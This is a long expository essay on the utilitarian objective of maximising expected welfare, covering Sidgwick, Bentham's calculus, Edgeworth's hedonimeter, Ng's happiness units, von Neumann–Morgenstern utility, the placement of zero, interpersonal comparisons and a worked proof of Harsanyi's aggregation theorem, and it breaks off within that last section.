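# Maximising welfare over all the effects of an action: how the objective is defined, estimated and replaced by proxies

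## What the objective says

Utilitarianism is the ethical theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone the act affects. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave the theory its classic form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and philosophers have argued ever since about what it means and whether it is true. Nobody can follow the theory without first settling what a unit of welfare is, whose welfare counts, how far ahead to look, and what to do about effects that nobody can foresee.

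The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) defined utilitarianism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907) as the theory that the objectively right conduct, in any circumstances, is whatever will produce "the greatest amount of happiness on the whole", counting everyone whose happiness the conduct affects. *Sidgwick's Ethics* (Skelton 2025) reports that John Rawls, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, thought the book contained the clearest formulation of the classical theory.

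Sidgwick was a hedonist, meaning that he equated welfare with happiness, which he defined as the surplus of pleasure over pain. He distinguished his definition from two views that people kept confusing with it. One is egoism, the idea that each person ought to seek their own happiness. The other is the psychological claim that everybody does seek their own pleasure. He pointed out that nothing immediately follows from this claim about seeking anyone else's pleasure.

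### The formula

Sidgwick gave his definition in words. He also thought it worth keeping in view what he called "the strict type of the calculation", the sum one would do if every relevant fact came with a number attached, since rough estimates go better when one knows what they are estimates of. In modern notation the sum looks like this. Choose the act $a$ with the largest

$$V(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a) \sum_i w_i(a,s)$$

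where

- $a$ is one of the acts open to the chooser;
- $s$ is a way things may turn out;
- $p(s \mid a)$ is the probability that things turn out that way if the chooser does $a$;
- $w_i(a,s)$ is the welfare of individual $i$ if the chooser does $a$ and things turn out that way.

The value of a possible outcome is the sum of the welfare of every individual in it. $V(a)$ is the sum of these values over all possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. This probability-weighted average is the expected value of the act.

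The formula fits on one line, which makes it look simpler than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a person can give up one and keep the rest. Five decisions behind the formula matter most here.

The term $w_i$ presupposes a unit of welfare. One cannot maximise a sum whose parts have no common measure. Sidgwick called the attempt "a mathematical absurdity", so he needed a scale on which every pleasure and pain has a place. A utilitarian who rejects hedonism and thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants needs a scale of desires instead.

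The inner $\sum$ is plain addition, so a gain to one person can offset a loss to another, and the total doesn't depend on who gets what. Maximising this total can therefore conflict with the old slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". If sixty people gain 1 unit each and forty people lose 2 each, most people are better off but the total falls by 20. Sidgwick dropped "of the greatest number" from his own exposition and wrote that the man who coined the slogan had eventually advised doing so. Whether to maximise the total or the average is a further choice.

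The index $i$ in that sum ranges over individuals, so defining the objective requires deciding whom to include. Sidgwick included every being capable of pleasure and pain, animals among them, as Bentham and Mill had. He granted that comparing human pleasures with those of animals is even more obscure than comparing one person's with another's, but thought it arbitrary to leave out any sentient being's pleasure.

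Leaving time out of the formula is also a choice, because it means that a unit of welfare two centuries from now enters $w_i$ with the same weight as a unit this afternoon. Giving later welfare less weight would require an additional term.

The remaining term, the probability $p$, has no counterpart in Sidgwick's definition, because his definition concerns what an act *will* produce. The formula reduces to his definition if we assign probability 1 to whatever would in fact happen and 0 to everything else. A chooser who doesn't know what would happen needs another source of probabilities, and the choice of source makes a difference.

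### Two projects

Suppose someone can fund one of two projects. Project A yields 100 units of welfare this decade and nothing later. Project B yields 40 units now and has a 1-in-10 chance of yielding 1,000 more in 200 years.

A is worth 100. For B there are two ways things may turn out. With probability 0.1 the late gain arrives and B yields 1,040 in all; with probability 0.9 it doesn't, and B yields 40. So

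$$V(B) = 0.1 \times 1{,}040 + 0.9 \times 40 = 104 + 36 = 140,$$

which is the same as $40 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000$. B wins by 40 units.

The numbers are invented, and they make the answer depend on the remote effect, meaning the consequence that comes late or falls far from the act's intended target. Without that effect, A is better by 100 to 40, but counting it makes B better whenever the chance of the late gain is above 6 in 100.

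Ranking B above A assumes that a unit of welfare is the same thing in both centuries, that units add up across people, that the people alive in 200 years are included, that their welfare has full weight, and that somebody knows the chance is 1 in 10. Later sections change these assumptions one at a time, which sometimes changes the ranking.

### Turning out best, and being the best bet

B is the better choice by the formula, but nine times in ten it will turn out worse than A, because the late gain never comes and B produces 40 units where A would have produced 100.

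Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, defines the two comparisons separately. As far as consequences go, one act is objectively better than another if its consequences are in fact better, and subjectively better if its consequences have a higher *expected* value, given the chooser's degrees of belief at the moment of decision. In the example, B is subjectively better, but there is a 9 in 10 chance that A is objectively better.

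Choosing by expected value can even guarantee that someone doesn't do the act with the best outcome. For example, a village can drill for water at one of two sites or mend its old pump, for a certain gain of 90 units. One site has a spring worth 100 units and the other has a pocket of gas that would do 100 units of harm, but nobody can tell which is which. Drilling at either site has an expected value of 0, so the village should mend the pump if it chooses by expected value. That seems the sensible choice, even though everyone knows in advance that drilling at one of the sites would turn out better.

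Utilitarians disagree about whether actual or expected consequences determine if an action is right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences determine what is right, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept that and call it blameless wrongdoing, since she could not have foreseen the crash. Others take the verdict as a reason to switch to expected consequences.

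Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, regards the dispute as unsettled. Harms that happen matter more than harms that merely might have happened, which favours the actual outcome. But telling people to do whatever will in fact be best is of little use when they are choosing, because they are almost never certain what that is. The actual-outcome standard may also not be well defined, because it compares what happened with a history that never took place. Greaves assumes determinism so that each precisely described act has one definite future. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, finds the foundations of the actual-outcome view highly dubious and considers ways to rescue it, including bringing in probabilities.

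Expected value is the better fit for the problem of choosing, and the formula uses it, but someone then has to decide whose probabilities to put in. Hooker sets out a range of answers: what the chooser believes, what people around the chooser believe, or what the evidence available at the time supports, whether or not anyone has drawn the right conclusion from it. These can differ in ordinary cases. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, a father, Bob, gives his children a hamburger without noticing that the meat is rotten, though a moment's attention would have shown him. The expected value of dinner was fine given Bob's beliefs but terrible given the evidence in front of him. Greaves works with the chooser's beliefs and mentions evidence as the alternative, adding that the choice between them makes little difference to most of her argument.

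### A standard is not a method

Critics have long complained that utilitarianism is impossible to follow because it seems to require working out every consequence of every available act, for every person, for all time.

The standard reply distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right. A decision procedure is a method for choosing, which Hooker describes as a belief about how best to make moral decisions and a disposition to decide that way. Utilitarians mostly offer the formula as a criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball though golfers don't calculate forces before a shot. Investment is perhaps a closer parallel. How good an investment is depends on its total return, yet many people do best by buying an index fund and leaving it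 alone.

The classical utilitarians already distinguished the standard for judging actions from the way people should decide what to do. Bentham wrote that he did not expect anyone to run through his calculus before every moral judgement, and Mill likewise did not expect people to fix their minds on the world at large. Sidgwick observed that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the one people consciously aim at. If experience shows that people produce more happiness when they act from affection or habit than from universal philanthropy, a utilitarian has reason to prefer those motives. The same reasoning can favour fixed rules over calculation.

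This distinction is independent of the one between actual and expected value. A person might hold that an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right, and still advise everyone to choose by expected value or by rule of thumb. Two utilitarians who disagree about Alice may disagree about the standard or only about the advice.

Some critics say that this reply leaves the theory with no use, because people who never consult the criterion might as well not have one. The usual answer is that the criterion still helps people choose between procedures and correct them with experience. That seems right, but it mostly moves the difficulty to the choice of procedure. To learn whether a rule does better than case-by-case judgement, somebody has to compare the effects of living by each, and those effects extend just as far into the future as the effects of single acts.

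In discussing how a person might plan for their own happiness, Sidgwick acknowledged that a complete forecast would never end. He proposed leaving out the less probable and less important contingencies, as a general does when ordering a march or a physician does when recommending a change of air. This is good advice when the omissions are small, but in the two-project example the improbable contingency accounts for most of B's value.

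### Why count everything

Sidgwick argued against ignoring effects beyond some limit, such as a century or the national border. He started with a single person, whose good is made up of parts that fall at different times. He thought a difference of date alone was no reason to care more about one part than another, and wrote that "Hereafter as such" deserves neither less nor more regard than "Now". He then treated everyone's good in the same way, as a whole made up of the goods of individuals, and found it self-evident that no individual's good matters more than another's from what he called the point of view of the Universe. He held that a rational being aims at good generally, and so must give the good of others the same weight as its own. He also held that the date at which people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness.

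He allowed exceptions: future goods are often less certain than present ones, some individuals may gain more than others from the same help, and most people do more good by looking after the few who are close to them than by attending to humanity at large. The formula already accounts for all three. Uncertainty lowers $p$, a smaller gain lowers $w_i$, and the advantage of helping those nearby appears as a larger total from helping them. None of these exceptions justifies excluding an effect because of where or when it happens.

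A bare cut-off does exclude some effects, with odd results. If the chooser ignores whatever happens more than 100 years ahead, and B's late gain would arrive in year 99, B wins by 140 to 100. If the gain arrives two years later, with the same people, benefit and 1-in-10 chance, B drops to 40 and loses. Anyone who sets the cut-off at 100 years needs to explain why that delay should change the ranking.

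Some limits do come with an explanation, such as one in the Stanford Encyclopedia that borrows the legal idea of proximate cause. Suppose I give a friend steak knives, and the pattern on the handles happens to remind her of something horrible her husband did, so she stabs him. He would have lived if I had given her spoons. In law and in most people's view, she still caused his death and I did not, because her free act came in between. A consequentialist could likewise count only proximate consequences when judging whether an act is right. According to the entry, nobody is known to have developed this view, and it departs a long way from the tradition, which counts everything that would not have happened without the act. Applying it to B would also need some care, because B's benefits in 200 years presumably depend on a great many free choices by other people.

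Sidgwick's argument is best read as placing a burden of proof. People who think that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers believe they can meet it, and some consequentialists build such extra weight into the theory from the start. Sidgwick was no more convinced that it is reasonable to aim at everyone's happiness than at one's own, and he thought that the two aims sometimes conflict. Skelton counts this "dualism of practical reason" among the book's lasting contributions. Because of it, Sidgwick did not think that reason alone could make an egoist adopt the utilitarian objective, even though he gave the most careful statement of it.

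## A unit of welfare for one life

In the formula, $w_i$ is a number for how well things go for one individual. Ranking outcomes from worse to better for that person isn't enough to determine it. Suppose Ana prefers a concert on Saturday to a walk, and a walk to a dentist appointment. Whether a certain walk is better for her than an even chance of the concert or the dentist depends on how much better the concert is than the walk, and how much worse the dentist is. Maximising expected welfare therefore requires a unit for comparing differences in welfare, and sometimes a zero as well.

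### The dimensions of a pleasure

In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham lists the features that make a pleasure or pain larger or smaller. For one person and one feeling, they are intensity, duration, certainty and "propinquity", or nearness in time. To judge an act, he adds fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow. If the act affects several people, he also adds extent, the number of people affected.

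He then starts with one of the people whom the act affects most directly, adds up the value of each pleasure that it seems to produce for that person, at first or later, and subtracts the value of each pain. He does the same for everyone else affected and adds up the results. If Tom's night out gives him 30 units of pleasure and a quarrel worth 5 units of pain, followed by a hangover worth 20 units of pain and a new friendship worth 15 units of pleasure, his balance is 20. The hangover is the impurity of the evening's pleasure and the friendship is its fecundity, so the balance already includes both headings.

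Most of this list is already in the formula. Certainty is the probability $p$, and extent is the number of people in the inner sum. Bentham remarks that fecundity and purity are strictly properties of the act, not of the pleasure. They stand for further effects, which the formula already counts. Propinquity has no counterpart, because the formula gives all dates equal weight.

Intensity and duration remain, and together they determine the size of a feeling. A clock can measure duration, but Bentham offers no way to measure intensity. He compares his method with the way people value an estate in land, which is worth more if the owner will have it for longer, with more certainty or sooner. He says the intensity of the pleasures the land will bring "is never thought of", because it depends on how each owner will use the land.

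### What has to be true of feelings

Sidgwick set out the assumptions needed to add up the pleasures and pains in a life. Every feeling must have some quantity of desirableness, which may be positive, negative or zero, and a pain must cancel a pleasure of the same size. Intensity then trades off against duration, so a pleasure one third as intense as another equals it in amount if it lasts three times as long.

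Some people deny that there is always such a rate of exchange. Sidgwick's contemporary Edmund Gurney argued that no amount of moderate pain can be as bad as extreme torture. Sidgwick answered that even very cautious people would not accept the greatest conceivable amount of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony. Their refusal is some evidence against Gurney, but it could also mean that people are bad at thinking about small risks.

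Subtracting pains from pleasures also requires a point where one turns into the other. Sidgwick called this point the "hedonistic zero", a perfectly neutral feeling that he thought we must pass through whenever pleasure gradually gives way to pain. He rejected as contrary to experience Epicurus's view that freedom from pain is the highest pleasure, which would put zero at the top of the scale. He also denied that neutral feeling is the normal human condition, because everyday life in good health is often mildly pleasant.

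Sidgwick defined pleasure as feeling that the person who has it apprehends as desirable at the time, considered merely as feeling. Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain, two leading psychologists of his time, defined it roughly by how hard people try to keep it. Sidgwick objected that people struggle to escape being tickled although it hardly hurts, and that exciting pleasures move us more than their pleasantness warrants.

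This definition makes each person the final judge of their own present feelings. It also gave Sidgwick an answer to Mill, who held that pleasures can differ in quality as well as amount. Sidgwick said that someone who prefers a nobler but less pleasant pleasure prefers something about the circumstances in which it arises, not the feeling itself.

### Doubts about comparing them

Sidgwick spent a chapter on objections to the whole procedure. The philosopher T. H. Green had argued that pleasant feelings cannot form a sum because each is over before the next begins. Sidgwick replied that the same is true of hours and days, which we still add together, and that nobody supposed the greatest sum of pleasure could be enjoyed all at once.

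He had more trouble with the comparisons themselves. At a good dinner he could sometimes tell which of two dishes pleased him more, but very often he could not. He was even less sure when he compared work with rest, or the pleasure of understanding something with the pleasure of doing good. These judgements also change with mood. Hungry people tend to exaggerate the pleasures of eating, and people who have just eaten undervalue them. He found it easier to imagine the discomfort of waiting to be seasick than the nausea, though he inferred from how he had judged them at the time that the nausea had been much worse. Calm reflection doesn't solve the problem, because some pleasures require an excitement that a calm person can't adequately imagine.

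Other people's testimony is of limited help in comparing pleasures. Plato argued that the philosopher's life is more pleasant than the sensualist's because the philosopher has tried both kinds of pleasure and prefers the intellectual kind. Sidgwick pointed out that this philosopher may have unusually feeble senses, and that the sensualist may get much less delight from thinking than the philosopher does.

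A deeper problem is that nobody can verify that each feeling has a definite quantity. A feeling exists only while someone feels it, and we can rarely feel two at full strength at once, so nearly every comparison involves a remembered or imagined feeling. Sidgwick accepted that the assumption of definite quantities cannot be verified, and claimed only that reflection on experience irresistibly suggests it and that experience does not contradict it.

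His practical advice was to compare the same kinds of pleasure repeatedly, in different moods, and average the results. Averaging removes errors that vary with mood but not a bias present in every mood, and he conceded that we can never tell how close we have come to the true scale. He still relied on comparisons of pleasures and pains, though he wanted another method to check them. His case for keeping the exact calculation in view is good if there is an exact quantity to estimate, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that there is.

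### The smallest noticeable step

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed a unit of intensity. He took the idea from psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. Gustav Fechner had measured sensations by counting just noticeable differences. Suppose someone holding 100 grams notices an addition of 2 grams but nothing less, and someone holding 200 grams needs 4 more. Each noticeable step multiplies the weight by 1.02. If all steps count as equal increases in sensation, the sensation of heaviness grows with the logarithm of the weight.

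Edgeworth applied this to pleasure. His principle is that just perceivable increments of pleasure are equal to one another, whatever the pleasure and whoever has it. The happiness in a single life of length $T$ is then

$$W = \int_0^T h(t)\,dt,$$

where $h(t)$ is the number of increments above zero at time $t$, and is negative when the person is in pain. An hour at 3 followed by two hours at −1 comes to $3 - 2 = 1$. For a whole population, he integrated over individuals as well.

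In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth imagined an instrument, the hedonimeter, that would record the intensity of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The area between its curve and the zero line would be the person's happiness. He worried that an hour may contain more experience in one state than in another, so he suggested weighting pleasure by the rate at which experience passes. If pleasure stands at 3 increments in one state and 2 in another, and experience passes twice as fast in the first, an hour in the first should score 6 and an hour in the second 2.

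Edgeworth argued that all just perceivable increments of pleasure are equal. If someone preferred one increment to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasurable, so it would contain at least two just perceivable increments and could not be a single one. He still called the equality "a first principle incapable of proof". His argument assumes that any difference worth preferring consists of further noticeable steps, which is most of what he needed to show. He compared the principle to the rule in probability that cases count as equally likely when we see no material difference between them.

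The psychologist S. S. Stevens later gave a reason to doubt the equality even for simple sensations. He asked people to assign numbers directly to how loud sounds seemed, and concluded that a just noticeable step between loud sounds feels larger than one between quiet sounds. Just noticeable steps in pleasure could presumably differ in size too.

Although Edgeworth treated increments of pleasure as equal, he believed that individuals differ in their capacity for pleasure and that this capacity rises with evolution. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) describes how Edgeworth built these differences into the mathematical functions he used to represent individuals. On this view, the same meal or income may be worth more units of pleasure to one person than to another.

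A century later the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1996), in *Happiness Surveys*, revived the unit and tried to make it usable. He was replying partly to researchers who thought that happiness can only be ranked, such as the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, who had written that he could say he was happier than as a teenager, but not twice as happy. Ng was certain that his own happiness in 1995 was between two and six times what it had been in 1967. He blamed the wide range on imperfect memory, and pointed out that memory makes rankings uncertain too. He couldn't say, for example, whether he had been happier in 1986 or 1987.

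Ng also revised Edgeworth's unit. A barely noticeable preference between two houses can matter far more than a barely noticeable preference between two cups of coffee, because one lives in the house for years. He therefore fixed the duration as well, defining his unit as a just noticeable difference that lasts for the shortest noticeable time. Ng could distinguish many shades of paint on his fence without being any happier with one than another, so only differences in how good one feels should count. A cup of coffee may also affect the drinker's health, which makes the pleasure of the taste a poor guide to its total effect on welfare.

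His solution was to measure something small and simple, then scale up. Repeated trials would show how many units better one ice cream is than another with a different taste but the same fat content. The person would then judge how many times larger the happiness of a whole day was than that difference. If the better ice cream is worth 5 extra units and the day's happiness was 40 times that, the day was worth 200 units. An error in either judgement carries through the multiplication, so a person who says 40 when the truth is 60 underestimates the day's happiness by a third.

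Ng spent about an hour explaining the concepts to 41 graduate students in Beijing, then gave them a questionnaire based on the unit. All of them answered, but they were a small and fairly uniform group, and he accepted that his explanations could have influenced their answers. The exercise shows that people can be taught to answer in these units. To treat one student's unit as the same size as another's, Ng, like Edgeworth, still needs the principle that the increments are equal.

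### Numbers from gambles

By the mid-twentieth century, most economists had stopped trying to measure pleasure and worked with preferences instead. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more than a ranking out of preferences by looking at choices between gambles.

Suppose Ana prefers a month in Rome to a month at the coast, and the coast to a month at home. Give Rome the number 100 and home the number 0. To find the number for the coast, offer her a choice between the coast for certain and a gamble that yields Rome with probability $p$ and home otherwise. Raise or lower $p$ until she is indifferent. If that happens at $p = 0.7$, then

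$$u(\text{coast}) = 0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 0 = 70.$$

We can use these numbers to predict her other choices. An even chance of the coast or home has an expected utility of 35. A 40 per cent chance of Rome and a 60 per cent chance of home has an expected utility of 40, so she should prefer the second gamble.

The method works if her preferences meet certain conditions:

- She can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle.
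- Whenever she ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers any gamble that contains the first to the same gamble with the second in its place.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets such conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some set of numbers. The unit and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we multiplied all Ana's numbers by 1.8 and added 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, home would be 32, the coast 158 and Rome 212, but she would make the same choices. Ratios between differences are still meaningful, because they don't change with the scale. On both scales, the step from home to the coast is 70 per cent of the step from home to Rome.

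People often break the conditions. Ng, who uses gambles as another way to scale up from his ice creams, thought that most apparent violations disappear when the outcomes are described fully, including the regret or excitement of gambling. He attributed the rest to mistakes. He may be right, but if a theorist can always add regret to the description, genuine violations are hard to identify.

Even if Ana's choices are consistent, her numbers need not measure her happiness. Suppose a hedonimeter would show that her happiness on the coast is exactly halfway between her happiness at home and in Rome. She may insist on a 70 per cent chance of Rome before she gives up the coast, because she dislikes risking a month at home. Her brother may feel the same about all three places but accept the gamble at 50 per cent. The coast then gets 70 on her scale and 50 on his, only because their attitudes to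 risk differ.

People also care about things other than their own happiness. A man may choose to learn a painful truth about his family, or give up a holiday so that his sister can study, and numbers derived from his choices will then be higher for outcomes in which he is less happy. Ng traces much of the confusion in this area to the word "utility", which economists have used both for a person's satisfaction and for an index of what the person prefers.

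These numbers measure what a person wants, so they might suit a utilitarian who thinks that welfare consists in getting what one wants. But the brother who pays for his sister's studies gets what he wants, and it is not obvious that his own life goes better for it. The numbers also don't provide a way to compare his wants with hers. John Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a sum of utilities from conditions on individual and social preferences, starts from numbers of this kind.

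### Goods that don't add up

G. E. Moore, a former student of Sidgwick's, attacked the idea of summing pleasures in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He still thought that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but denied that pleasure is the only good. His best-known example compares two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. Moore held that it is better for the beautiful world to exist. Sidgwick thought it reasonable to pursue beauty only as far as it contributes to happiness or to the excellence of human life.

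The beauty of Moore's unseen beautiful world makes no one's life go better. Anyone who agrees with Moore that it still has value would have to add a separate term to the formula for goods that belong to no one, but could leave every $w_i$ unchanged.

His other objection does affect $w_i$. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. His example was a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought the object and bare awareness each have little value alone, but great value together.

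Edgeworth's integral ignores the order of moments within a life, because rearranging them doesn't change the total. A life that rises steadily from misery to contentment therefore has the same total as one with the same hedonimeter readings in reverse. Many people would say that the first life is better for the person who lives it. If they are right, a more accurate hedonimeter won't help, since the mistake is in adding up the moments. A hedonist can reply that an improving life normally includes hope and pride, which the readings would already reflect. If the readings are exactly equal, it's much harder to be sure that the order matters.

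One could also avoid adding up moments by assigning numbers to whole lives. The gambling method allows this, because the outcome of a gamble can be a whole life. But the person choosing would have to imagine entire lives and gamble on them, which is far harder than choosing between holidays.

Sidgwick had already challenged people who recognise goods other than pleasure to say how much truth is worth compared with beauty, and how much pain is worth accepting for the sake of either. He wrote that he had neither found nor been able to construct a systematic answer that deserved serious consideration. Moore didn't provide a scale. He judged personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty to be by far the greatest goods we know, and left particular comparisons to reflection. Sidgwick has the advantage of comparing only one kind of thing, but it is smaller than it looks because his comparisons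 rest on reflection too.

### Where zero is

The scales also differ over whether zero means anything. As long as the same people exist whatever the chooser does, the position of zero doesn't affect which outcome has the higher total. Suppose Ana and Ben have welfare 10 and 6 in outcome X, and 7 and 8 in outcome Y. The totals are 16 and 15. If zero is moved to 4 on the old scale, everyone's number falls by 4 and the totals become 8 and 7, so X is still ahead by 1.

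Now let Y also bring a third person, Cal, into existence, with a life at 3 on the old scale.

| Total welfare | X: Ana and Ben | Y: Ana, Ben and Cal | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at 0 | 16 | 18 | Y |
| Zero at 4 | 8 | 6 | X |

If we set the zero point at 0, Cal's life adds 3 to the total, but if we set it at 4, his life subtracts 1. Moving the zero point changes whether we count his life as good for him, even though the life itself is the same.

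The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction doesn't fix a zero point for welfare, so we can put zero wherever we choose. Hedonists can, in principle, define zero as the welfare of a life whose pleasures and pains balance exactly. Ng considered this the one level of happiness that different people can identify in the same way. A person with great joys and equally great sufferings is at zero, and so is a person with few joys and sufferings that balance, even if we can't compare the size of their joys.

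Ng complained that ordinary surveys don't record whether a person's welfare is above or below zero. One common question offers the answers "very happy", "fairly happy", "not too happy" and "unhappy", and someone who picks "not too happy" could be on either side of zero. A rating of life satisfaction from 0 to 10 has the same defect unless the survey states which number is neutral. Ng proposed showing people a curve of ups and downs, asking them to think of their whole past in that way, and having them judge whether the area above the neutral line is larger than the area below it. People who don't accurately remember how they felt will find this difficult.

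Sidgwick was confident that the average human life is above zero. His main evidence was that most people, in most conditions, act as if death were one of the worst evils. This is odd evidence from someone who had refused to measure feelings by how strongly they move us. People might try to stay alive out of fear or instinct even when their lives contain more pain than pleasure.

The position of zero can also reverse the choice between the two projects. Suppose B's late gain of 1,000 units consists of 100 lives at 10 each that would not otherwise exist, while its 40 units now, and all of A's 100, are improvements for people who exist either way. If zero belongs at 4, each new life is worth 6 and the late gain shrinks to 600, so

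$$V(B) = 40 + 0.1 \times 600 = 100,$$

and B only ties with A. With zero at 5, B falls to 90 and loses. But if the late gain is an improvement of 10 units for each of 100 people who will be alive in any case, B stays at 140 wherever zero is.

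## Adding welfare across people

Utilitarians have to compare one person's gain with another's whenever they add up $w_i$ over everyone an act affects. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) shows how ordinary such comparisons are with the example of someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and might give it to whichever friend would enjoy it most.

### A common unit

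Say the two friends are Ana and Ben. On a scale built from Ana's choices between gambles, the concert is 10 units better than an evening at home. On Ben's scale it is 6 units better. We can't conclude from this that Ana should get the ticket, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary. We could just as well double all of Ben's numbers, which would make the concert worth 12 units to him. Comparing or adding the two people's numbers makes sense only if there is some reason to think that one of Ana's units is the same size as one of Ben's.

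Harsanyi pointed out that adding welfare across people requires us to compare their gains and losses, but not their levels of welfare. If Ana gains 2 units and Ben loses 1, the total rises by 1 whether or not Ana was better off than Ben to begin with. By contrast, Rawls's principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, when applied to welfare, requires us to know who is worst off, but not how one person's gain compares in size with another's.

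The best-known opponent of such comparisons was the London economist Lionel Robbins. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he denied that they have any scientific standing, but he didn't want people to stop making them. He took a similar view of national income, which is computed using assumptions he called conventional. He didn't object to the computation as long as economists knew what they were assuming.

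Robbins explained how he came to this view in a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He recalled a story about an Indian official who tried to explain Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to refute him by the methods that settle other factual disputes. He preferred to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and thought this assumption came from ethics. He also thought the dispute had only very slight practical implications.

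Harsanyi believed that economists and philosophers under the influence of logical positivism had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. People get different amounts of welfare from the same resources because they differ in their genes, upbringing and experience. If $R_i$ lists all the traits of person $i$ that matter here, and $A_i$ is what that person has, then

$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i),$$

where $V$ stands for psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We know little about $V$ and will often misjudge it, especially for people from a very different culture, but a judgement that may be mistaken is not therefore meaningless. Harsanyi did allow for hopeless cases. If some people claim to get great joy from a very esoteric kind of abstract art that leaves everyone else cold, there may be no way to tell whether they really do.

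This answers the objection that other minds are too hard to know. Whether it answers Robbins is less clear, because choices alone can never reveal $V$. Multiplying the Brahmin's whole scale by ten would not change any of his choices. Evidence about brains or behaviour bears on the question only if we add a principle that links it to amounts of welfare, such as Edgeworth's principle that just perceivable increments of pleasure are equal. Ng relies on that principle in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, where he defends interpersonal comparisons against the many modern economists who reject them.

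Economists who wanted to avoid the problem could still recommend Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit someone and harm no one. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, describes the difficulties this programme, the "new welfare economics" of the 1930s and 1940s, ran into. Almost every policy has losers, and an economist who can't compare people's welfare can't recommend giving a million people a large benefit if it costs one person a bus fare. To get round this, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that a policy passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. If a landlord gains £1,000 and a tenant loses £600, the policy passes. But the test was meant to avoid comparing people's welfare, so it leaves open whether the landlord's gain in welfare is larger than the tenant's loss.

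### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told his readers to sum up the good and bad tendencies of an act, but never explained why they should add and not combine the numbers in some other way. Mill and Sidgwick took addition for granted too. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi derived it from three premises about gambles:

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
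- Society's ranking satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

"Society's ranking" need not be anybody's preference. We can read it as a ranking of what is better overall, and each person's ranking as what is better for that person. Harsanyi proved that if the premises hold and $u_i$ are numbers that represent each person's ranking, then

$$W = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

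represents society's ranking, for some weights $a_i$ and a constant $b$.

The following two-person example, adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), shows why. Ana and Ben may each spend a month at home, at the coast or in Rome. These options are worth 0, 0.7 and 1 on Ana's scale, and 0, 0.5 and 1 on Ben's. Society's scale runs from 0, when both stay at home, to 1, when both go to Rome. How good is it on that scale if both go to the coast?

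Consider two gambles on the toss of a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Both go to the coast | Both stay at home |
| Apart | Only Ana goes to the coast | Only Ben goes to the coast |

Either way, Ana has an even chance of the coast and an even chance of home, and so does Ben. Both are therefore indifferent, and by the third premise society is too. Since society ranks gambles by expected value, and both staying at home is worth 0, it follows that

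$$S(\text{both at the coast}) = S(\text{only Ana at the coast}) + S(\text{only Ben at the coast}).$$

Now keep Ben at home and look at Ana. She is indifferent between the coast and a 70 per cent chance of Rome, and Ben's month is the same whichever she gets, so society is indifferent as well. If $a$ is the value to society of sending only Ana to Rome, sending only Ana to the coast is worth $0.7a$. By the same reasoning, sending only Ben to the coast is worth $0.5b'$, where $b'$ is the value of sending only Ben to Rome. So sending both to the coast is worth

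$$0.7a + 0.5b',$$

a weighted sum of their own numbers. If it is equally good to send either of them to Rome alone, both weights are one half and the answer is 0.6.

This short proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur with any outcome for Ben, which Harsanyi assumed only tacitly at first. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. The third premise also allows zero or negative weights. To rule these out, we must add that society prefers one gamble to another if the first is better for someone and worse for no one.

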